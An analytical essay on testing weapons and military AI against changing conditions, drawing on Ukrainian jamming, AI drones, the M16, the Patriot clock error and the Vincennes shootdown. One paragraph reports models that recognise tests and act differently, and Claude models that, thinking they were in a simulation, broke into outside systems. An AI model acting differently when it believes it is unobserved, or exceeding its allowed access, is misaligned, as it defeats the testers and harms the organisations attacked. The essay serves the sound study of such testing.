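The war in Ukraine shows how an adaptive enemy can make a weapon less effective within months. Many Western guided weapons steer by GPS, whose satellite signals are weak enough for a transmitter on the ground to drown out. Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, had a reputation for "one shot, one target". According to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024, its hit rate fell from more than 50 per cent in early 2023 to less than 10 per cent some months later, so a gun crew needed more than ten shells for a hit instead of about two.

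The assessments attributed the decline to Russian jamming but cautioned that the lower figure is rough, because crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and observers missed many of the impacts. Crews also disliked the shell because it needed slow calculations and programming. The Ukrainians stopped using it, and the United States stopped sending it.

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, lost accuracy twice in Ukraine. It arrived in February 2023. In March a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised its accuracy, but a month later leaked American documents showed concern about jamming, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. Some bombs missed by as much as three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July, although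 it stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year.

Testers could have foreseen the first decline. Russia's jammers were known, and a senior American official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected them to defeat some guided weapons. As with the Mark 14, a trial could have included the missing condition. But no trial in the spring could have included the measures behind the second decline, because the Russians stepped them up in response to the improved bomb.

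A test result therefore describes how a weapon performs against the enemy as it was at the time, and it goes out of date sooner if the enemy can see the weapon working and has a cheap way to interfere. Not all weapons decline at the same rate. By the same assessments, nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 bombs, a smaller type, hit their targets, and Ukrainian officials thought Britain's Storm Shadow missile less vulnerable because it has two means of navigation besides GPS. But Ukraine had received the GBU-39 only in November 2023, and the assessments ended the next April. JDAMs and Excalibur had also started well. The officials expected the weapons that still worked to become much less effective within a year.

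The makers of military AI can replace a model much faster than a factory can replace a shell. This helps them respond when the enemy adapts, but it also means that test results go out of date sooner. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that updates may come in hours or days, and that without them a model will "go stale". He suggested that combat units might need their own qualified AI testers, because sending every update back to a central test facility would take too long in a war.

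### Drones with AI guidance

Jamming is one of the main reasons to put AI on drones. A drone that can recognise its target through its own camera needs no radio link or satellite signal for the last part of its flight. There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether this works, partly because many of the drones had more basic problems.

Anduril, an American company, supplied Ukraine with Altius attack drones and Ghost reconnaissance drones. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 after the drones lost communication and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed in American tests, away from Russian jamming, and one of them fell 8,000 feet, according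 to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could throw its Ghost aircraft off course. An Anduril spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 had incorporated the lessons.

The German company Helsing markets its HX-2 strike drone on the strength of its AI. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders after problems at the front. According to the summary in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026), the drones had difficulty taking off and lacked some of the AI components meant for autonomous control. Kyiv Post, citing a German defence ministry presentation, reported that only 25 per cent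 of the drones launched in one Ukrainian regiment's frontline tests.

Helsing (2026) disputed the story the same day. It said that the front-line tests had succeeded, that Ukraine had approved the drone for use, and that the unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000 more. The two accounts may describe different rounds of testing, since the ministry's presentation dates from November 2025. Later, the company told the German broadcaster DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front so far for a basic assessment of the drone's wartime performance, and that it was still adapting the drone to changing jamming. It did not answer DW's question about the hit rate. An army can reasonably approve a weapon before it has a firm hit rate, but in that case the approval is not evidence of how often the weapon hits its target.

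In a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, by contrast, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets, according to Razomua's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. The organisers wanted realistic conditions, with moving units and electronic interference. But the people jamming the drones in an exercise are on the same side, work to a schedule, and don't have months to study the drone and change their methods.

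If three drones in four never leave the launcher, the test gives very little evidence about target recognition, just as torpedoes that ran too deep gave little evidence about the firing pin. Manson gives a more direct assessment in the podcast with Bateman, where she says automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the Pentagon's autonomous drones. She attributes much of this to algorithms that arrived late, the difficulty of fitting them to many types of drone, and manufacturers who preferred their own software.

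### Data that the developer has never seen

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI responds to distribution shift mainly by controlling who sees which data. The Department of Defense distinguishes four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to set the model's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and tune the settings that control training | Developers, with access for testers |
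| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measures how the model copes with new and operationally realistic data | Testers only |

The last set is the most important. It must share no items with the others, and testers must not give it to the developers. It must include some data that resembles the training data and some that does not, known as out-of-distribution samples. In the invented example, these would be pictures of snow, forest or a different sort of tank. The set should also allow for false or mistaken inputs and grow over time.

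Secrecy matters because developers who can see a test will end up designing for it, even with good intentions. If they try fifty versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, some of that score comes from luck with those particular pictures. A withheld set gives a fairer measure, but it can become less reliable as detailed failure reports reveal more of its contents to the developers.

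Two frames taken a second apart on one flight are almost the same picture, but the rule on overlap treats them as different items, so a tester could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The manual sensibly suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data and how closely they match the place of use, but it offers these measures as examples and does not require them.

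Testing a model on an independent dataset can show that it does badly in snow, and by how much, before anyone depends on it. The dataset is also cheap to reuse. The Bureau of Ordnance balked at spending $10,000 a torpedo on tests, while a computer can run a recogniser over a million stored images in hours. Collecting and labelling the images is the expensive part. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote swear words on the pictures. The agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

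The dataset cannot cover conditions that nobody has recorded. The manual tells testers to draw on existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use, but in 2021 planners could have written a scenario about tanks in snow without having drone footage of them. The manual also allows testers to fill such gaps with synthetic (computer-generated) data. This is useful, but a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but when it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots on board switched it off because of the manoeuvres that had excited its developers.

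Tests on stored images also cannot show how an enemy will react. For that the manual lists adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system themselves. The attacks include evasion, or deceiving the model with misleading inputs, as the Marines did, and data poisoning, or corrupting the data it learns from. Poisoning matters more once armies routinely retrain models for new environments. An army that retrains on pictures from the battlefield lets the enemy supply some of the training data, for instance by parking decoys where drones will film them.

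These attacks are compulsory only in live-fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. For tests of the AI model itself, they are among the things testers "may include". A targeting program in a headquarters could therefore be tested on a thorough independent dataset and never face a live opponent. Making the attacks optional seems wrong for a system whose targets will be trying to hide.

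Adversarial trials can prove that a trick works, but testers can only guess how often an enemy will use it. If every attack fails, the trial shows only that those testers did not find one that works. Testers can test a learned system realistically, but in a narrower sense than the Mark 14's critics had in mind. They can measure how it performs in specified surroundings, against a specified set of tricks, on a given date, and they should report these conditions with the score.

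### Language models that recognise a test

Unlike a torpedo, a recent language model can sometimes tell a trial from a battle, from the wording of a request or an implausible detail in the scenario, and it may then behave differently. It can also mistake real use for a trial. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside organisations' systems. In a headquarters, an assistant that drafts cautious plans in an exercise might be less cautious in use, and one that takes a real request for an exercise might treat the consequences as fictional. Testers can reduce the first risk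 by using recorded headquarters traffic instead of invented scenarios, which are easier to spot. They would still have to compare the model's answers in the trial with logs of its answers in real operations.

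## Testing the version that is fielded and the use it is put to

A test result applies to the version tested and the way the testers used it. If either changes, the result may no longer hold, however realistic the trial was. After early trials of the M16 rifle, the US Army changed the gunpowder in its cartridges, and many of the rifles jammed in Vietnam. In 1991 an Army crew ran a Patriot air defence missile system for more than 100 hours against a kind of target its designers had not planned for, and it failed to track a missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

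### A new powder for the M16

The M16 began as the AR-15, a light automatic rifle that a private company developed in the late 1950s. The fullest account of its troubles is the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), an internal history written for the Chief of Staff. In 1958 tests of only four rifles of each type, the AR-15 was more reliable than the M14, the Army's heavier new rifle. In tests up to 1962, it malfunctioned 14.3 times per 1,000 rounds, against 11.6 for the M14. By the 1962–63 evaluation, the AR-15's rate had fallen to 3.0.

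In its early demonstrations and tests, the rifle fired cartridges loaded with IMR 4475, a powder that Du Pont made in small hollow tubes. The Army then planned to buy 150 million rounds, and Du Pont said it could not meet the specified combination of bullet speed and chamber pressure. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* attributed the problem to mass production and reported that Olin Mathieson went on to supply most of the ammunition with its own "ball" powder, made in tiny spheres.

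The change mattered because the M16 uses gas from each fired cartridge to reload. Some of the gas escapes through a small hole in the barrel and drives the bolt backwards, which pulls out the empty case. A spring then pushes the bolt forward with a fresh cartridge. Ball powder produced less pressure in the chamber but more at the hole, so the bolt moved faster. The specification allowed 850 rounds a minute, but some rifles approached 960. At that speed the bolt's carrier could bounce as it closed, and the cartridge then failed to fire.

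Army testers compared the powders between 17 March and 10 April 1964 but did not measure the rate of fire. On 24 and 25 March, a representative of Colt's, the rifle's manufacturer, told the programme's coordinating committee that ball powder pushed the rate above the limit, but the Army still approved the powder.

The omission is understandable, because the testers were choosing ammunition and the rate of fire is a property of the rifle. A similar gap had caused trouble a year earlier. Eugene Stoner, the rifle's designer, had changed the shape of the chamber, but nobody told Remington, which kept testing its cartridges in a barrel of the old shape. Some of those cartridges blew their primers, and others left the bullet stuck in the barrel when a user unloaded the rifle.

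In a reliability test during the Army's 1965 and 1966 comparison of small arms, the M16 stopped 20.56 times per 1,000 rounds, against 4.76 for the M14. Frankford Arsenal, an Army laboratory, fired 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles and confirmed that ball powder raised the rate of fire and the number of malfunctions. The panel warned that conditions and definitions of a malfunction varied between tests, so such figures are better evidence of a trend than of the exact malfunction rate.

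Colt responded with a heavier buffer, the part that cushions the bolt at the end of its travel. In the same comparison, a nearly identical Colt automatic rifle with this buffer had 3.02 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, compared with 11.15 for the M16. The new buffer went into production in December 1966, but it also tuned the rifle to the new powder. In January 1968, testers in Panama fired cartridges loaded with a newer powder from Du Pont, which had also made the rifle's original powder. The newer Du Pont powder gave the bolt less energy, and the testers found that it contributed to malfunctions. The Pentagon suspended its use in ordinary cartridges.

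### Acceptance firing with the wrong ammunition

Colt's fired every rifle before delivery and put one rifle from each production lot through 6,000 rounds. Until the new buffer arrived, Colt's used the Du Pont type of powder in these tests. By September 1966 American forces in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) concluded that officials had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test. Colt's had told the Army that more than half would fail on rate of fire if it had to use both powders. The U.S. Army panel that answered the subcommittee's findings agreed with this one and found no document to refute it. The only mitigating point the panel offered was that the project manager had blamed the high rate of fire on poor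 manufacturing quality control. The panel rejected the charge that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

The arrangement is defensible from Colt's side, since the company did not choose the powder. But the Army should then have tested the combination soldiers would carry, and it did not do so in time.

### Chambers, brushes and training

Soldiers had most trouble with a different fault. After a shot, the empty case sometimes stuck in the chamber, and the soldier usually had to push it out with a rod from the front of the barrel. The subcommittee named ball powder as the major contributor to malfunctions in Vietnam. The panel agreed about malfunctions overall but not about stuck cases, and its evidence on stuck cases is fairly good. In tests, failures to extract had dropped after the change to ball powder, presumably because the faster bolt pulled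 harder. Ball powder left more visible residue, but the panel found no evidence that this had raised the failure rate in Vietnam. In the Panama test, however, carbon around the firing pin kept some rifles from firing.

The panel attributed the stuck cases to dirty or corroded chambers, worn parts and poor control of the hardness of the brass cases. Colt's did not plate the chamber with rust-resistant chrome until 1967. When the Marine Corps inspected its rifles in Vietnam, it judged about 65 per cent of them unserviceable because of pitted chambers. Testers had run some 250 tests on the M16 but just two in the tropics, the only region where American troops had used it in combat. A rifle that had been through a rainy season was, in effect, a different version from the same rifle when new in a dry laboratory.

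Chrome plating reduced the stuck cases, but the Army adopted it with little evidence. The Army had sent 12 plated rifles to Vietnam for evaluation, but a technical team that looked for them in May 1967 found only two of the rifles and no useful data.

Soldiers also lacked equipment and training that the rifle required. By June 1963, Air Force marksmen and the rifle's designer had said it needed a chamber brush. The Army signed a contract for brushes in May 1966, but some riflemen still had none in February 1968. One brigade received its M16s ten days before it left for Vietnam. The standard eight-hour course did not at first include automatic fire, which soldiers used about a third of the time in combat. In an early 1968 survey, about 23 per cent of the men were oiling their ammunition, against all instructions.

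The Army first explained the failures by saying that soldiers were not looking after their rifles. A technical team that visited in late 1966 blamed poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. This explanation resembled the Bureau of Ordnance's complaints about submarine crews, but it had more truth in it. The panel agreed that the lack of training and cleaning materials had contributed heavily, though it thought that improving the rifle deserved equal emphasis. The Army had chosen to send the rifle without enough brushes or training, so a trial with well-equipped, well-trained men would not have tested it under the conditions the troops faced.

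The Army had two further arguments. First, the commander in Vietnam had asked for the rifles urgently in December 1965, and the panel thought the extra firepower had helped units repel attacks despite the malfunctions. Second, the rifle had entered service "off the shelf". The Army's testing rules covered weapons it developed itself, and the panel found them insufficient for commercial products. Most military AI now reaches the armed forces as a commercial product.

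### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery there had not tried to intercept it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a study by the congressional audit office GAO, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since its last restart and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer cut it off after 24 bits. The stored value was too small by about one part in 1,048,576. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was short by 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576, which is 0.3433 seconds.

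A software update made the Patriot's timing error harmful. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that a radar tracks a target by the time between two pulses, so if both times are short by 0.3433 seconds, the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The Army had modified the twenty-year-old program for the fast missiles of the Gulf War, and one change added a more accurate way to convert the time. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a slightly wrong time from a more accurate one, and the whole 0.3433-second error remained.

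After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and examines only a small region around that point, known as the range gate. If nothing is there, it drops the track. The prediction is the last position plus speed multiplied by elapsed time, so an error in time becomes an error in distance. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
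|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres at 100 hours.

Both figures were far too large. Israeli crews had recorded a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and Army officials said that the system lost a Scud when the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20, or 20 hours. By GAO's figures, the edge of the gate was about 137 metres from its centre, and after 100 hours the Scud was about five times that distance from the centre.

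Earlier use had not exposed the fault because the Army had planned to use the Patriot differently. It was designed for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. Crews would move it every few hours to avoid detection, and each restart would reset the clock to zero. Even with the half-finished update, the gate for a target at that speed would have shifted by only about nine metres after four hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and kept running. They also had no built-in data recorders, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared this would shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, which is how the Army learned of the problem.

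The Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target and did not calculate the 20-hour limit. The software reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the attack. In the meantime, a restart would have removed the error in 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all, but the battery would at least have tracked the missile.

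### What can change in an AI system

An AI targeting system has more parts that can change than a rifle has, and most of them are easier to change. For example, a supplier may retrain the model on new pictures or replace it. According to the Department of Defense manual for testing AI, different training runs on the same data can produce different models, so even an exact repeat may create a new version. Under the manual, testers should also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer, such as one on a drone.

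A system can also behave differently while its model stays the same. Image recognisers give each object they detect a confidence score, and the software shows only objects that score above a threshold. If an administrator lowers the threshold from 80 to 50 per cent, analysts see more real tanks and more false ones. A language model follows standing instructions that its users may never see. If someone edits a line of them to make answers shorter, the model may start leaving out doubts about a source. A new data feed is the closest parallel to the M16's powder. If images start coming from a satellite with a different resolution, the model may behave differently even though every component still meets its own specification.

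The way a system is used can change without any technical modification. A recogniser performs one task, but a general-purpose language model will answer almost any request. A staff officer who has found it good at summarising intelligence reports may well ask it to suggest which targets to strike first. Testers may have checked its summaries thoroughly but never tested how well it prioritises targets.

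Some new uses come from features that the supplier includes without being asked. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not requested. A supplier could add a feature to command software in the same way, and there it could do more harm than a chatbot in a maintenance office.

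The manual tells developers of supervised models to define the training context, and calls for "model cards" that state each model's purpose and limitations. These help only if people write down what they learn. GAO found that officials at the federal disaster agency had noticed a damage-assessment model confusing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse on images from new regions. They passed the finding to the supplier but did not document it, and the agency kept the contract for another year.

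### Rerunning the old tests

Version control means recording every change to a piece of software and keeping the earlier versions. For an AI system, the record would have to include the weights, training data, instructions, settings, feeds and surrounding programs. Engineers can identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to track changes through data and model versions. It also tells testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

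In a regression test, engineers rerun the old tests on the new version to find out whether it has lost anything. A higher overall score can hide such losses. Suppose a recogniser labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and its successor labels 920 correctly. The successor could have gained 50 images that the old model got wrong and lost 30 that it got right. If 25 of those 30 show ambulances that the new model labels as military trucks, no commander should want the update. Testers therefore have to compare the versions image by image, or at least category by category.

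Regression tests take little effort to run on recognisers, and the manual recommends automating them as far as possible. Language models are harder to test this way because their wording varies from one run to the next. Testers must repeat each question and judge the content of the answers, and that judging can be unreliable.

A regression test cannot find a failure in a situation that the old tests left out. If the Army had replayed its European air-defence scenarios on the updated Patriot, with the clock starting at zero each time, the software would probably have passed.

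Differential testing, which the manual also mentions, could have helped. Testers give the same input to two similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. The old and new time conversions agreed almost perfectly after a minute but differed by a third of a second after 100 hours, so testers who gave both a large clock value would have seen the problem. For AI, a headquarters could run an old model in the background alongside the new one on live data and have analysts examine the cases where they differ. The method needs no labelled answers, but it misses any mistake that both models make.

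### When a change needs a new operational test

Holding a field exercise every time someone edits a sentence in the instructions would be unreasonable. It would also be dangerous, because a slow check can keep a needed correction from the troops. The corrected Patriot software spent ten days in transit, and another month of trials would have delayed it further. The manual requires each programme manager to set criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding, but it doesn't specify those criteria. It also requires the test strategy to include a plan for noticing changes in the design or surroundings.

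Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found the Pentagon's general rules for buying software even weaker. They took an imaginary AI programme through the planning documents of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main route for such purchases. The core guidance gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions, how to govern its training data and what to do as its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps. The study examines rules, so it cannot show what real programme offices do. Its list of governing documents also omits the Director's manual, which would at least require a programme that follows it to write down some criteria.

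The M16 and the Patriot suggest what those criteria might be:

| Change | Check for every release | Reason for a new operational test |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Old tests, compared item by item | It does worse on anything the mission depends on, or produces a new kind of advice |
| Instructions or settings | Old tests on the complete system | Operators see noticeably more, less or different advice |
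| Data feed | Comparison of the new data with the tested data | The feed brings in a sensor, region or type of source that the trial lacked |
| Use | Review of what people actually ask the system to do | A new mission, a new kind of user, or a longer or faster operation than in the trial |

Such a scheme would work only if testers compared each release with the version that passed the operational test and someone ran the checks on the assembled system. If each release were compared only with the previous one, a rule that tolerates a loss of one percentage point per update would let ten updates lose ten points. The Army's powder test shows how little a component test may reveal, and the manual makes the integrated system the focus of testing.

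The requirement in the last row is the hardest to enforce. A supplier announces a new model, but a staff can start using an old one for something else without any announcement. Logs of users' requests would show the change if someone were assigned to read them. The Patriot office had in effect received such a log from Israel, but officials decided that the Israeli crews were using the system in an unusual way.

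### Access to vendors' models

The Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to make sure testers have a model's training data and technical specifications. It also says testers should work to get contracts that give them access to the trained weights, the training settings and the developer's computing environment. Testers can then check whether the test images resemble the training images and whether the developer's scores are sound.

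Such terms are realistic when the Pentagon pays a contractor to build a recogniser. They are much less realistic for a commercial language model, because its weights are among its maker's most valuable secrets and its training data are too large for anyone to inspect. The manual also does not cover these models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. According to GAO, agencies often buy AI as a continuing service. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it or adjust the filters around it without changing the product's name.

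Maven's history shows how much depends on the contract. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the software quickly. They then could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also struggled to decide which data rights they needed, and wanted more training on the subject even after a two-day meeting with lawyers. GAO studied only 13 purchases, chosen for variety, so these troubles may not be typical. But officials at all five agencies in the study struggled to decide how to test AI before and after a purchase.

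Testers can measure how a system behaves without access to its weights, but they need to run the exact version that users will get, on test material the supplier cannot see. White House guidance that GAO cites asks for this kind of hidden test material. The General Services Administration already runs performance tests on leading commercial models, partly to judge whether a new version is worth its higher price. When a model's training data is secret, testers can write new questions from recent exercises to reduce the chance that the model has already learned the answers.

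Outside tests do not show why a model fails, which makes it harder to predict where else it will fail. A tester with access to the training data might notice that it contains no snow, but without that access the tester would have to think of testing in snow unprompted. Testers should probably insist on at least a fixed version, notice before any change, time to run the tests, and the right to keep the old version until the new one has passed. These steps take time, which is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon rule to deploy new models within 30 days. Models whose weights anyone can download avoid much of the problem, because the armed forces can hold their own copy and nobody else can alter it.

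### Whether "the fielded version" has a fixed meaning

Testing the fielded version can still work for AI, although that version may not stay the same. Models, instructions and feeds change all the time, and the same language model can give two answers to the same question. GAO adds that AI systems, as federal law defines them, learn continuously from experience. If every fielded system did that, the version that passed a test would soon no longer be the one in use.

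Most AI systems do not keep learning while in use, as the National Academies' study for the Air Force noted. When a system changes from one day to the next, the difference is usually in a file, and an engineer could have kept a copy of the earlier version. A system whose answers vary can still be tested by running more trials, just as testers fire more rounds from a rifle because its bullets do not all hit the same spot.

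A model is easier to test than a rifle in one respect, because all copies of its file are identical and a defective copy can't skew the results. Individual M16s varied. The Army's 1965–1966 comparison used only two M16s in its tests of adverse conditions, and one of them already had a consistent problem ejecting its cases. Testers kept using it and counted its failures against the design.

So the reply that every version can be frozen and logged is largely right about the software but weaker about everything the software is connected to. Testers can record and replay a day's data feeds, but they can't freeze the feeds themselves, because a targeting system has to work on current data. They can't freeze what users ask of it either. A frozen version also goes out of date, as Maven's algorithms would have done in Ukraine without retraining, and it keeps any security holes it started with.

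A verdict on such a system therefore needs to list the parts that were tested and state the use they were tested for, with numbers where possible. The Patriot never had a statement of its tested use. Its crews could have followed an instruction such as "tested for 14 hours of continuous running; restart before then", but they had only a warning about very long run times, and the system was still running after 100 hours.

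## Testing the operators together with the machine

Operational testers evaluate how a unit performs with its equipment, so their result depends on who is in the unit. The law calls for typical users partly because engineers and hand-picked crews, unlike a newly posted lieutenant on a night shift, know a machine's weak points and work around them, often without noticing.

When a machine gives advice, the operators' part in a failure is easy to miss. A soldier knows when a rifle has jammed, but a crew that misreads a display, or trusts one that is wrong, may not notice until after it has fired. American air defence crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft in both ways. In 1988 the crew of a Navy cruiser acted on a mistaken belief even though the ship's computers held the correct information, and in 2003 Army Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong.

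### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's newest combat system, which uses a powerful radar and computers to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the episode from the ship's data tapes in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

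The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later two missiles hit it, eight miles from the ship. The tapes and the crew's reports disagreed on nearly everything that mattered:

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | A civilian code throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
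| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent towards the ship |
| Speed | Level at about 380 knots near the end | Increasing |
| Route | Inside its air corridor, about three miles off the centre line | Turning off the route to attack |

The wrong code probably came from another aircraft. Planes carry a transponder, a radio that answers an electronic challenge with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker followed the aircraft, but the window in which the equipment listened for replies stayed over the airport, because operators had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the equipment could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached the label "F-14" to the track on a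 large screen, where the crew's mistake now appeared next to the radar data.

The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept calling out a falling altitude while his console showed a rising one. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he already believes. Fogarty thought the man might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude.

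Another explanation, given by Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, is that the captain asked about the airliner using its old track number. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the captain got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, which was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred on the data link between ships. But his timeline shows that an operator briefly called up the old number shortly before the missile launch and found an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, so Cox may well be right.

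Whatever the cause, nobody checked the reported altitude. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only as text on a small read-out at each console. The officer advising him on air threats had the correct figure in front of him, but told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the men reporting. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. In that time, a gun jammed and the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks.

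The commander of the frigate USS *Sides*, eighteen miles away, had judged that the aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that the commander did not pass on his view because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave it a better picture. The cruiser did have the better radar, but its crew mistakenly believed the aircraft was a threat.

### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. He judged that the captain had acted prudently given what he was told, and recommended no discipline. When part of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described them largely as blaming people rather than the system.

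This is probably right about the components, but it would be a poor verdict in an operational test, because the ship and her crew together shot down an airliner. The hidden altitude and the listening window that stayed behind were both part of the design. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approved the findings but asked for better displays, so that a captain would not have to shift his attention between screens in an emergency.

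The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered on 3 July. Crowe thought they were probably not decisive, since a hostile aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The Navy could have investigated the question by running a similar scenario with twenty crews in a simulator and giving half of them a display that showed whether the aircraft was climbing.

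Critics of the inquiry object mainly to what the public version left out. Cox says the censors removed the fact that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters, against standing orders, in pursuit of gunboats that were not attacking merchant ships. Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong. The *Sides*'s commander, David Carlson, wrote that other officers had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he guessed that the crew felt they had to prove the value of Aegis. The captain, Will Rogers, described himself very differently in his book, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* points out. If the critics are right, the captain himself created some of the time pressure that excused the decision.

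### What the crew had practised

According to the Department of Defense investigation, the crew had practised against air strikes, shore-launched missiles and fast boats before the ship reached the Gulf. In one exercise off the Philippines, they also had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. But the ship left at short notice, so it missed part of a fleet exercise and two exercises meant for ships bound for the Gulf. One officer on air defence duty had not finished qualifying for his post. Some naval experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach* thought the Navy's preparation of crews was partly to blame.

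Service in the Gulf gave crews little practice with airliners either. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in one week of July, but of the 150 aircraft that American ships challenged by radio in the month before the shootdown, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew could easily come to expect that the aircraft it challenged would be military.

Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right codes, close to simulated attackers. This is a good rule for any test of people who decide whether to shoot, because a crew that fires at everything would get a perfect score if every unidentified aircraft in the exercise were hostile.

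### Patriot's friendly aircraft

The Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 failed to engage a missile. In the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft.

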